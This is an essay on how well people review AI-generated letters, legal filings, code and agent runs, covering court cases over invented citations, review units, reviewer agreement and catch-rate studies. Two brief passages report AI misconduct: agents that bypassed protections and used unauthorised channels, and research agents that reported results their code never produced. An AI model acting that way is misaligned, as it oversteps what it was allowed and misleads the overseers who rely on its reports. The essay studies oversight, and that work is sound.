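Lawyers can't fulfill their duty just by labeling text as AI-generated. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York dealt with a brief that cited six decisions ChatGPT had made up. One lawyer did the research with ChatGPT and asked it whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT said yes. His colleague signed the brief without reading any of the decisions.

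The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. But under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. The court fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. It put a lot of weight on the fact that the pair stood by the cases for weeks after the airline's lawyers said they couldn't find them.

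In the leading English judgment, from June 2025, the High Court dealt with two cases it had heard together, *Ayinde v Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In *Ayinde*, a claim about housing for a homeless man, a barrister cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI, and the court did not accept the explanation she gave instead. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it.

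The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they would be responsible for a trainee's work. The court referred the lawyers in the case to their regulators and warned that worse cases could lead to contempt proceedings. It said guidance alone was not enough, and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical steps to make sure lawyers followed it.

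The American Bar Association's guidance on generative AI, *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses an AI tool to summarise a large set of contracts may not have to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts and finding the summaries accurate. This doesn't conflict with the ICO's objection to spot checks, because the lawyer is responsible for the quality of the advice and no rule requires a human to take part in each summary.

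Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court cases involving material that AI invented. It held about 500 cases by early November 2025 and was growing by a few a day. Many of the cases involve people who represent themselves. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the database, because it includes only inventions that a court noticed and nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants now draft with AI. Most of the cases came after newspapers around the world had covered *Mata*, so the threat of sanctions clearly doesn't make everyone check, even when they only need to look up a case.

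### Checking a decision and answering for a text

Article 22 and the British rules apply when a decision is about to affect someone. An organisation can break them by not reviewing the decision properly, even if the decision was correct. The rules for lawyers make whoever signs a text responsible for it. They leave that person some freedom in how to check it, and usually matter only when something turns out to be wrong. Article 50(4) combines the two approaches by calling for both a review and a responsible person, but a publisher can avoid both requirements by labelling the text.

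Making an organization answer for its texts has a clear advantage for open-ended output, because nobody has to find a decision in them. If the agency had to answer for its letters, it wouldn't matter whether "no point in applying" was a decision or bad advice. The version that leaves out the sixteen-hour rule might also be covered, since a text can mislead by what it omits.

A Canadian tribunal applied this approach to a chatbot in 2024. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow this. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It didn't need to ask whether a human had reviewed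 the chatbot's answer. The passenger discovered the error when the airline refused his claim, but the cleaner may never learn that she was eligible. In many countries, it is also harder to sue a welfare agency for bad advice than an airline.

Court filings also suit this model unusually well. The opposing lawyer has the skill and motive to look up every citation, and anyone who does can easily recognise an invented case. A lawyer also signs few enough filings to read them, and can lose the right to practise. The agency could print an official's name on 10,000 letters a day, but a recipient could not tell from the name whether the official had read her letter.

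Code meets some of these conditions. When an engineer merges a change, the version history keeps their name next to every line of it. However, there is no opposing engineer with a reason to look for faults, and the people the nightly run skips can't see the code. Most programmers also have no professional licence to lose, so in practice the employer answers for the software.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will impose stricter liability on software manufacturers. It treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless, so it can't escape liability by showing that someone reviewed the code. The directive covers injury, damage to property and some loss of data, but not a benefit that someone never received.

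Agents fit less well, because it is unclear what a person would sign. An official who signs before the run can answer for the agent's instructions and access, such as permission to change every record when the task needed only a few hundred. An official who signs afterwards may have to read hundreds of steps to check changes the agent has already made. Making one official answer for everything the agent did during the run would lead to the government blaming the reviewer for a flawed system, as Ben Green warned. It would be fairer to make the official answer for the set-up and the agency for the rest.

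### The ICO's questions about agents

European and British law largely leave such questions about agents to general rules. The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that neither the EU's AI Act nor Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act, which rewrote the British rules on automated decisions, expressly addresses them. The ICO treats agents as the responsibility of the organisations behind them. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said in October 2026 that the autonomy of agents "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO had by then asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections and used unauthorised channels.

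The ICO's call for evidence ran from 8 October to 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests under its six themes. Eight concern transparency, more than any other theme, and five concern automated decisions. The call is not binding, but the ICO will use the answers in its guidance and in the statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

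Several of the ICO's requests are about work that has no single decision to review. The ICO asks how logging can support lawful decisions that an agent reaches in several stages, such as whether two records belong to the same person. It also asks for logs that record which agent took each action and reveal any tampering. Finally, it asks about summaries after a task that show what the agent did and whose data it used. An official could read such a summary in a minute or two. But if the agent writes it, the official has another generated text to check, and it may leave out the action that mattered most.

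## What should a reviewer look at, and what counts as a fault?

Someone who reviews a loan refusal knows to look at the refusal and the application behind it. With a generated letter or an agent's run, whoever designs the oversight has to choose the unit of review, the piece of work the reviewer judges. It could be one claim in one letter, or the instructions behind all 10,000 letters the benefits agency sends each day. Each unit makes some faults easy to find and others nearly impossible, and a review can take from seconds to hours depending on the unit.

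### Single claims

The smallest common unit of review is a claim, a statement that someone can check against a source and find true or false. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a tool that splits AI-generated answers into claims. It removes content that can't be verified, sets aside ambiguous sentences that the context doesn't clarify, and then rewrites the rest as claims that make sense on their own.

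Suppose the agency's reply to the woman who cleans offices reads: "Thank you for your letter of 3 March. The disability supplement is for people whose disability limits the work they can do. As you are now in work, there would be no point in applying." This splits into four claims:

- She wrote to the agency on 3 March.
- The supplement is for people whose disability limits the work they can do.
- She is now in work.
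- Because she is in work, she would not get the supplement if she applied.

Only the last claim, that there is "no point in applying", is false. To discover this, a reviewer has to look up her twelve hours a week and the sixteen-hour rule, neither of which is in the letter. A tool that extracts claims is also most likely to leave this one out, because it sounds more like advice than fact, and a reviewer who saw only the extracted list would not know it was missing.

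Metropolitansky and Larson therefore test how the text is split into claims. Every claim must be true if the text is true (entailment). Together, the claims must capture everything checkable in the text (coverage). Each must include enough context that adding more wouldn't change the verdict (decontextualization). "You can earn more without losing money" may be true of one benefit and false of another, so the claim has to name the benefit. Metropolitansky and Larson don't require claims to be as small as possible, because splitting has no natural end. A sentence about a plastic bag ban in California can eventually be split into claims like "California exists". *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, describes the evidence on whether splitting helps as mixed, since it can improve accuracy but also add noise.

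Checking claims is slow. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) describes a test in which 15 AI responses contained 410 claims, about 27 each. At a minute per claim, checking one response would take nearly half an hour. The agency's letter has only four claims, but checking 10,000 such letters at that rate would still occupy about 95 people.

### When every claim is true

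If the agency deletes the letter's last sentence, the two remaining claims are both true, but the letter may still discourage the woman from applying. A reviewer who checks only whether the claims are true will pass it.

The order of true statements can mislead too. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and had an AI model retell the same events in a different order, so that they implied different causes. In their example, a man's violence comes before a break-up in the true version, but in the misleading one it appears to follow from the woman's outing with someone else. Automatic checkers then scored both versions. A checker that verified each fact separately scored the true summary higher 50.45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best checker, an AI model that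 read the whole text, did so 64% of the time. Newer models would probably do better than the small ones they used, but even a more capable checker can't detect a misleading order if it looks at each fact alone.

### A code change, a plan or an action

A code change is larger than a claim, but it is clearly defined. The reviewer sees a diff of the lines the agent added and removed, and usually test results too. Zhu and Cai suggest that a narrow coding agent with tests and a diff may be easier to verify than a stronger general agent that clicks through an account. A reviewer can spot a wrong condition or a password left in the code, but the diff doesn't show the unchanged code that relies on those lines or the people the code affects. If a one-line change skips records with a blank income field, the reviewer can read it in a minute but may need an afternoon to find out whose income fields are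 blank.

An agent can also write a plan for an official to read before it starts. If it proposes to merge any two records with the same name and date of birth, the official can see within minutes that it will sometimes merge two strangers, and correcting the plan costs almost nothing because the agent hasn't changed anything yet. But a plan can't reveal what the agent will come across in the records, or whether it will do what it proposed. (How often people actually reject plans and single actions is a question for a later section.)

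Another option is to review only actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file that has no backup. The official can catch a wrong recipient in seconds if the permission prompt shows the address. But the official doesn't see the earlier steps, so a request to delete "the duplicate" looks fine even when the agent matched the wrong two people an hour ago. This option also misses damage that builds up from reversible actions, such as copying the wrong address into a thousand records. It doesn't narrow down the 10,000 letters either, because the agency can't take back any of them once posted.

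### Finished work and whole runs

A reviewer can check the finished product by opening the web page, running the program or reading the report. This can take just minutes, and it shows whether the product works in the cases the reviewer tries, but not how the agent produced it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of AI agents doing research projects, notes that an agent may report a result its code doesn't produce, or describe a method that its logs show it never ran. A reviewer can't detect either problem from the report alone.

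A reviewer who reads the whole trajectory can find such things if the log recorded them, but this is slow. Annotators for *TRAIL* (2025), a collection of agent runs with labelled errors, took 30 to 40 minutes to label one run, and four rounds of verification brought the total to about two hours. If the agency ran 100 agents a day, reading each run once would keep seven to ten people busy. Runs have probably grown longer since, and checking only some of the steps also has limits.

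People who have all the steps may still be unable to find the one that went wrong. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students read long failed runs and picked the step that caused the failure. Two students who read the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of the comparisons their answers were more than 20 steps apart. *CodeTracer* (2026) reports much better agreement for coding agents, where annotators started from the failing test and traced the error back step by step. An official can't do this with a run that seems to have gone well, because there is no failing test to start from.

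For the duplicate records, the merge might be a better unit to review than the step or the run. The official would see the two original records beside the combined one and decide whether the originals belong to the same person. Most merges would take under a minute to review, but the official would miss anything the agent did outside a merge. Designers can define a unit like this when they know which harm worries them most.

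### Standing instructions

The largest unit is the set of standing instructions that shapes every output: the prompt, the letter templates, the rules the system consults, and the tools and permissions it has. One official could read all of this in a morning. If it contains an old version of the sixteen-hour rule, or an instruction to "discourage applications that are unlikely to succeed", the official can correct every future letter by changing it there.

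The official can't tell from the instructions how the system will apply them. The system may be given the correct rule and still write "no point in applying". Zhu and Cai treat the model, the software around it, its environment and whoever delegates the work as one configured system, because a change to the available commands or feedback can alter the results even if the model stays the same. So the agency would have to repeat this review, along with some trial letters, whenever it changed any of these parts. That would still be far less work than reading all the post.

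### Writing down what counts as a fault

Whatever the unit, "is this letter good?" is a poor question to put to a reviewer, who has to decide what "good" means before answering. A written standard replaces it with narrower questions. The agency's might be:

- Does every statement about the claimant match her file?
- Does every statement about what she can get follow from the rules as they apply to her?
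- Does the letter include every fact on the agency's list for this kind of enquiry?
- Does it present anything as checked or settled that the agency has not checked?

The last question comes from *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing generative AI. Under this method, a system is at fault if it claims more certainty or verification than its evidence supports, even if nothing contradicts what it said. This standard is useful for reviewing an agent's summary of its own work, where "I checked all 4,000 records" may be the most important sentence.

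A reviewer catches the letter with the missing rule by asking the question about listed facts. Medical researchers have worked out a fairly detailed way to check for omissions. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took questions that general physicians had sent to specialists and listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in response, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Specialists rated how much good or harm each would do. An AI system's advice could then lose marks for recommending a harmful action or for leaving out a necessary one. Individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. *IatroBench* (2026), which scores the two kinds of harm separately and uses an AI judge, also found more harm from omissions than from harmful recommendations in all six models it reports on.

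A reviewer who only checks what a text states would therefore miss most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found. Their method requires the list to exist before anyone reads the output. If the agency's list requires every reply about the disability supplement to mention the sixteen-hour limit, the letter that leaves it out fails, and reviewers need not argue over whether it is misleading. The agency would need a list for each common enquiry, and unusual ones would still depend on the reviewer's judgement.

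Severity levels keep reviewers from treating a misspelled town as seriously as a lost benefit. The agency could call a fault severe if the recipient may lose money, miss a deadline or have her data exposed, moderate if she will have to phone to sort it out, and minor otherwise. A single severe fault would stop a letter, and both versions of the letter to the cleaner would contain one.

### How far reviewers agree

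If two reviewers apply the same standard to the same letter and reach different verdicts, the result depends on who happened to read it. The obvious measure is the share of items on which they agree, but two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

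Suppose two officials read the same 100 letters and each fails 20. They both pass 70 letters and both fail 10, so they agree on 80%. If each had picked 20 letters to fail at random, both would have failed about 4% (0.2 × 0.2) and both would have passed about 64% (0.8 × 0.8), for a chance agreement of 68%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common convention, a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 counts as substantial agreement.

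Now suppose faults are rarer. Each official fails four letters, and they have only one of those in common. They agree on 94 letters out of 100, but chance alone would give about 92, so kappa falls to 0.22. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports a similar result, with experts agreeing 92.6% of the time and a kappa of 0.067, and attributes the low kappa to how rare the faults were. That explanation is correct, but kappa still matters. The agency cares most about the seven letters that at least one official failed, and the officials agreed on only one of them.

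Agreement on generated text can be fairly low even among experts. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026), 31 Belgian clinicians judged 30 AI summaries of hospital discharge letters, using 61 questions about layout and 33 about content. The median kappa between two clinicians was 0.36, with a range of 0.07 to 0.56. They agreed least about the medication section, which also had the most invented information. Missing information was the most common error overall.

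The wording of a question seems to affect agreement between reviewers at least as much as the material does. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two annotators agreed in 32 of 35 cases on which value an agent had carried forward after a tool gave it a faulty one. They agreed in only 24 of 42 cases (kappa 0.17) on whether the agent had "quietly" replaced the value. For *AgentBoundary* (2026), annotators gave identical ratings 91.5% of the time for the risk of an agent's tool use and 49.6% of the time for its helpfulness. *Autorubric* (2026) compares two sets of labels for the same items and finds that disputes about factual accuracy are typically about whether an omission is an error.

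Specific written criteria probably help. Two annotators for *LPS-Bench* (2026) had a safety criterion written for each case and disagreed on only 6 of 216 agent runs. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators judged more generally whether an agent had respected its stated limits, and they disagreed on 32 of 160. The tasks and the people differed, so the criteria may not explain the whole gap. Practice helps too. Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators agreed more on which sentences contained a factual claim as they practiced, going from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one on a measure similar to kappa.

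Some published figures make reviewers look more reliable than they are. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 for labels on coding agents' failures, but both annotators worked from the same AI-written draft, which may have made their answers more alike. Researchers can also drop difficult cases, as *AURA-Eval* (2026) did with eight samples that were ambiguous or had more than one defensible label, but the agency still has to answer difficult letters.

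Agreement isn't accuracy, either. Two officials who both trust a fluent letter will agree perfectly and both miss the fault.

### What the reviewer needs

A good unit and a clear standard are of little use to a reviewer who can't act on what they find. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

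- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: the overseer can choose a course of action and follow it through, which someone bored or exhausted may be unable to do.
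- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

All of these are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The units of review differ most on power and knowledge.

| Unit of review | Can the reviewer still change the outcome? | Does the reviewer have the facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Yes, until the agency posts the letter | Only with the file and the rules to hand, and never for omissions |
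| Code change | Yes, before the merge and often after it | Yes for the changed lines, less so for the people affected |
| Plan | Yes, and cheaply | Only about what the agent proposes |
| Irreversible action | Yes, for the last time | Only what the prompt shows |
| Finished product | Partly, since side effects may remain | Yes for the result, not for how the agent reached it |
| Whole trajectory | Often too late for that run | Yes in principle, if the reviewer can take it all in |
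| Standing instructions | Yes, for every later output | Not about any particular person |

None of the units rates well in both columns. The reviewer has the most power early on, when the least information is available, and gets the fullest record only once the agent has finished.

Self-control and intentions depend more on the job than on the unit, though small units make the work repetitive. At two minutes a letter, an official reads 210 letters in a seven-hour day, and the last fifty are unlikely to get the same attention as the first. Sterz and colleagues also warn about role conflicts. The agency would create one if it judged the same official on how many letters go out. Making overseers explain themselves can also backfire, because an official who has to file a report each time she stops a letter may let doubtful ones through.

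Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible. On that view, an official with two minutes and no access to the claimant's file isn't responsible for missing the false sentence, even if the agency's procedures assign them responsibility. People in that position seem to feel this too. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one.

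### Dividing the work between people

Sterz and colleagues ask whether a given person is effective. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on their conditions but spread oversight across several people and three layers. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or stops individual outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, someone looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the system or the way people work with it. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. At the agency, an official who reads a letter before posting it works in the real-time layer, and a team that reviews the standing instructions and a month's complaints works in the systemic one. This partly solves the problem in the table, because one person can have the power and another the facts, provided they talk to each other.

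Gaube and colleagues also divide epistemic access into three parts: whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer notices it, and whether the overseer interprets it correctly. A failure in each part needs a different remedy. The official with two minutes lacks information, so the agency should show the woman's hours and the sixteen-hour rule beside the draft. Someone reading a long trajectory has the information but may not notice the step that matters, so they need a smaller unit to review or a way to highlight that step. A reviewer who notices that a letter doesn't mention the sixteen-hour limit, but doesn't realize that this matters, needs a written standard.

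The framework's test of oversight is whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, which is a better test than whether someone pressed a button. Its support so far comes from worked cases in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, not from a trial showing that it reduces harm. Most of these cases involve clearer decisions than a letter does. Gaube and colleagues focus on real-time oversight and accept that it may not be feasible for systems of several interacting agents, which might need limits built in before use.

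Their hiring case also showed a risk in dividing the work, because each of the two official overseers could leave a problem to the other. At the agency, the official who reads the letters may assume that whoever approved the instructions checked the sixteen-hour rule, while that person may assume that somebody is reading the letters.

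## How well do people catch faults in generated text and code?

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of faulty items they detect out of those they review. An organisation can't calculate it from its ordinary records, because those records omit faults that nobody noticed. Researchers instead plant known faults, called seeded faults, among sound items and count how many the reviewers find. For generated text, the most useful experiments of this kind come from medicine.

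### Doctors editing drafted replies

Some hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients' online portal messages, and a doctor edits each draft before sending it. This is much like reviewing the benefits agency's letters, except that the doctor has years of training in the subject. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well 20 primary care doctors from one hospital system in the Baltimore-Washington area caught errors in such drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each doctor handled 18 simulated messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers checked whether the doctors removed each error before sending the reply.

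On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, so the high miss rate doesn't come from one unusually hard draft. 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

The experiment was small, with twenty doctors and four errors, and nobody's health depended on the replies. Doctors might read more carefully when a patient they know is waiting, or less carefully at the end of a long day. Faults were also unusually common, at more than one draft in five. If 2% of the agency's 10,000 daily letters contained a false statement about eligibility, reviewers who caught a third of those 200 letters would still send out about 133. Naito (2026) notes in *Flow-by-Flow* that reviewers check less when errors are rare, so their real catch rate might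 well be lower.

The shares of AI drafts that clinicians use and edit are easy to log, but they are poor substitutes for a catch rate. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts. This is weak evidence of strict review, because the system drafted an answer to every message, including the 80% that got no reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in pilots had to edit nearly every draft before sending it, and that drafts were generally longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves. But a doctor can shorten a draft and make the greeting warmer while leaving a wrong dose in place.

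### Doctors with wrong advice to hand

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors put the right diagnosis first 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for doctors whose recommendations were sound.

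The trial measured lost accuracy, but its results also allow a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the doctors with flawed advice did as well as the others on the three cases where their advice was sound, they must have been right about 62% of the time on the other three to average 76.1% over all six. That is nearly twice the catch rate in the patient-message study, partly because some doctors never saw the wrong advice. NEJM Clinician puts the share who consulted ChatGPT at about 70%. The task may also matter. These doctors had to produce their own diagnosis, whereas a doctor with a drafted reply can simply send it, and the agency's reviewers are in the same position as that doctor.

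Experience seems to help somewhat. In the mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists rated 50 images, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

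*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI advice. The review also notes that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check independently. If that is true of officials too, it is another reason to show the woman's hours and the sixteen-hour rule beside the draft.

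### Fluent prose and citations

Both groups of doctors in the Pakistani trial read ChatGPT's fluent prose, so the trial can't show what fluency contributed to the problem that NEJM Clinician calls a "fluency trap". The radiologists saw only a suggested category, with almost no prose, and still went along with it. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse, but says that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

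Readers still have good reason to be wary of fluent text. Naito cites research showing that people tend to judge a text true when it is easy to process. This is a reasonable shortcut with human writing, since someone who can explain the disability supplement clearly has usually had to learn the rules. But a language model writes equally smooth sentences whether it has the rules right or wrong, so readers can't use smoothness to judge accuracy. Readers also tend to go back over a clumsy sentence, and may then notice that it's false, but they have no such prompt to reread a fluent one like "There would be no point in applying."

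In experiments that Naito cites, people rated the same content as less accurate when it was labelled "AI-generated", whether or not it was true and whoever had written it. The label makes readers more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. An official who doubts every letter a little more will therefore stop more correct letters as well as more false ones.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tested whether reviewers treat code differently when told that a machine wrote it. The researchers took code that people had written before October 2021 and told some reviewers, in a comment, that a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI had generated parts of it. Other reviewers saw the same parts without the comment. Eye tracking showed that reviewers who saw the comment spent more time but gave the code the same scrutiny. So telling reviewers that a machine wrote something may not make them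 examine it more closely.

Citations mislead much as fluent prose does. Readers take a reference as a sign that someone looked something up, and looking it up again takes effort. Even academic peer reviewers, who should be good at checking references, appear to miss invented ones that anyone could expose with a search. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two major computer science conferences, contained at least two references that were probably invented.

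That estimate covers only accepted papers, and reviewers may have rejected others over their references, so it isn't a catch rate. Peer reviewers also spend their time mainly on the research and may never read the bibliography, whereas an opposing lawyer has a reason to check the citations in a court filing. A real source that doesn't support the claim next to it is harder to catch than an invented one, because the reviewer has to read the source as well as find it. To isolate the effect of citations, researchers would need to give reviewers the same false statement with and without a reference and compare how many caught it. Mitchell and colleagues found evidence that users take citations as a sign of accuracy, so adding a reference probably lowers the catch rate, but their evidence doesn't show by how much.

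### When reviewers run out of time

Some of the best evidence on how time affects review comes from patent examiners, who review long technical documents. Naito describes a study of promotions that reduce the hours an examiner gets for each application. After promotion, examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Promoted examiners presumably know the job at least as well as before, so the lost time probably explains the change.

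Naito puts the general point as an inequality. If V is the number of outputs needing review in a period, L the time a proper review takes and C the reviewers' total time, then proper review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

When the volume of output (V) grows and review capacity (C) doesn't, reviewers have to skip some items or spend less time on each. The number of missed errors is V × p × (1 − d), where p is the share of outputs with an error and d is the catch rate. More output therefore increases missed errors both by raising V and by lowering d.

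*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of code changes they merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, each active developer was proposing about twice as many changes a month as in early 2025, and about 90% of all changes carried the company's label for AI-written code.

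The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were contributing, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Humans approved about half of all changes without comment throughout. Automated review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%.

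If the company started with 1,000 changes a month, these percentages mean that about 110 of them had no human review. By the end, it had 3,100 changes a month, and about 990 had no human review. Reviewers commented on more changes, roughly 650 instead of 390, but the number with no human review grew ninefold.

Reviewers didn't review AI-written changes less carefully than others. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review. AI-written changes also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. The lack of time seems to have reduced the review of all code, whoever wrote it.

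AI-written changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, often get even less review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes there get no review, and that other AI agents do much of the reviewing that does happen. Even a human comment may be an instruction to the agent rather than an assessment of the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people worked with AI, changes from contributors with little stake in a project were approved faster and with less scrutiny than changes from its core members. The reverse was true when people wrote changes without AI.

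*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 1,278 code repositories belonging to 179 prominent AI developers, rather than GitHub as a whole, which includes many personal projects that nobody would expect a second person to review. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no signs of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the analysis weights changes by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it. The review rate fell below 30% among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents can't fully explain why it is low.

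### Do reversals measure missed faults?

Two measures gave no sign that reviewers at He and colleagues' company were letting more bad code through. The share of changes that reversed earlier merged ones declined slightly, and engineers who submitted AI-written changes were not especially likely to follow them with a bug fix within 7 or 14 days.

This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it gives little information about the catch rate. Engineers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, traces it to that change, and decides that undoing the change is better than patching it. Probably nobody would notice the problem with the agency's change that skips people with a blank income field, because it causes no crash. If someone does notice, the 14 days may well have passed by then.

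A steady reversal rate can hide a large increase in missed faults. Suppose 10% of changes are faulty. At first there are 100 changes and reviewers catch 60% of the faulty ones, so 4 get through. Engineers later notice and reverse 2 of those. Then output rises to 310 changes and reviewers catch only 20% of the faulty ones, so about 25 get through. Fewer people now know the code, so engineers notice and reverse only a quarter of those, or about 6. The reversal rate is 2% both times, but the number of faulty changes left in the software rises from 2 to about 19.

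These numbers are invented, and the company's data also have more favorable explanations. The AI tools may have written better code than the engineers did, or the automated reviewers may have caught faults that people no longer looked for. Human review may also always have caught few faults of the kind that lead to reversals. He and colleagues say that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that they can't rule out a loss of quality.

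Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to see how much of the extra code produced with AI tools reaches users. After developers had adopted every generation of AI tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, they saved 180% more code changes (commits) but published only 30% more releases. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces the study examined, but total use of apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them.

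Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall in releases to human bottlenecks such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. Extra code is therefore a poor replacement for the people who review and release it. This is evidence about how much reviewers can handle, not how many faults they find, because a careful reviewer who rejects bad code and an overworked one who never gets to it would both hold releases back. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only through ratings and downloads, so they can't tell whether the new apps are poor or just hard to discover.

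### Security flaws in working code

Security flaws are hard for reviewers to catch because the program still works. In *Insecure by design?*, Glas, Nirschl and colleagues show ChatGPT code that correctly lets people upload files to a website but also lets an attacker overwrite other people's files or upload a harmful program. Someone who tests it by uploading a photo will see nothing wrong. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites the BaxBench benchmark, in which attackers could exploit roughly half of the AI-written server programs that otherwise worked correctly.

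In an early experiment, Perry and colleagues asked people to write code with or without an AI assistant. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that 36% of those with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into input such as a web form, compared with 7% of those without it. Those with the assistant were also more likely to think their code was secure. The assistant was an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, so the 36% figure is mostly of historical interest, but the overconfidence may not have gone away. Glas and colleagues cite later interviews in which developers were confident they could spot flaws in AI output but performed worse than they expected.

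Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026, *From Preventive to Reactive*) interviewed 15 professional engineers about security, then observed them writing code with Google's Gemini between November 2025 and January 2026. None of the engineers asked for secure code in the first prompt, even when they had just explained the relevant danger in the interview. The AI assistants didn't add security measures unless told to, so the security of the code depended heavily on what each engineer knew and asked for.

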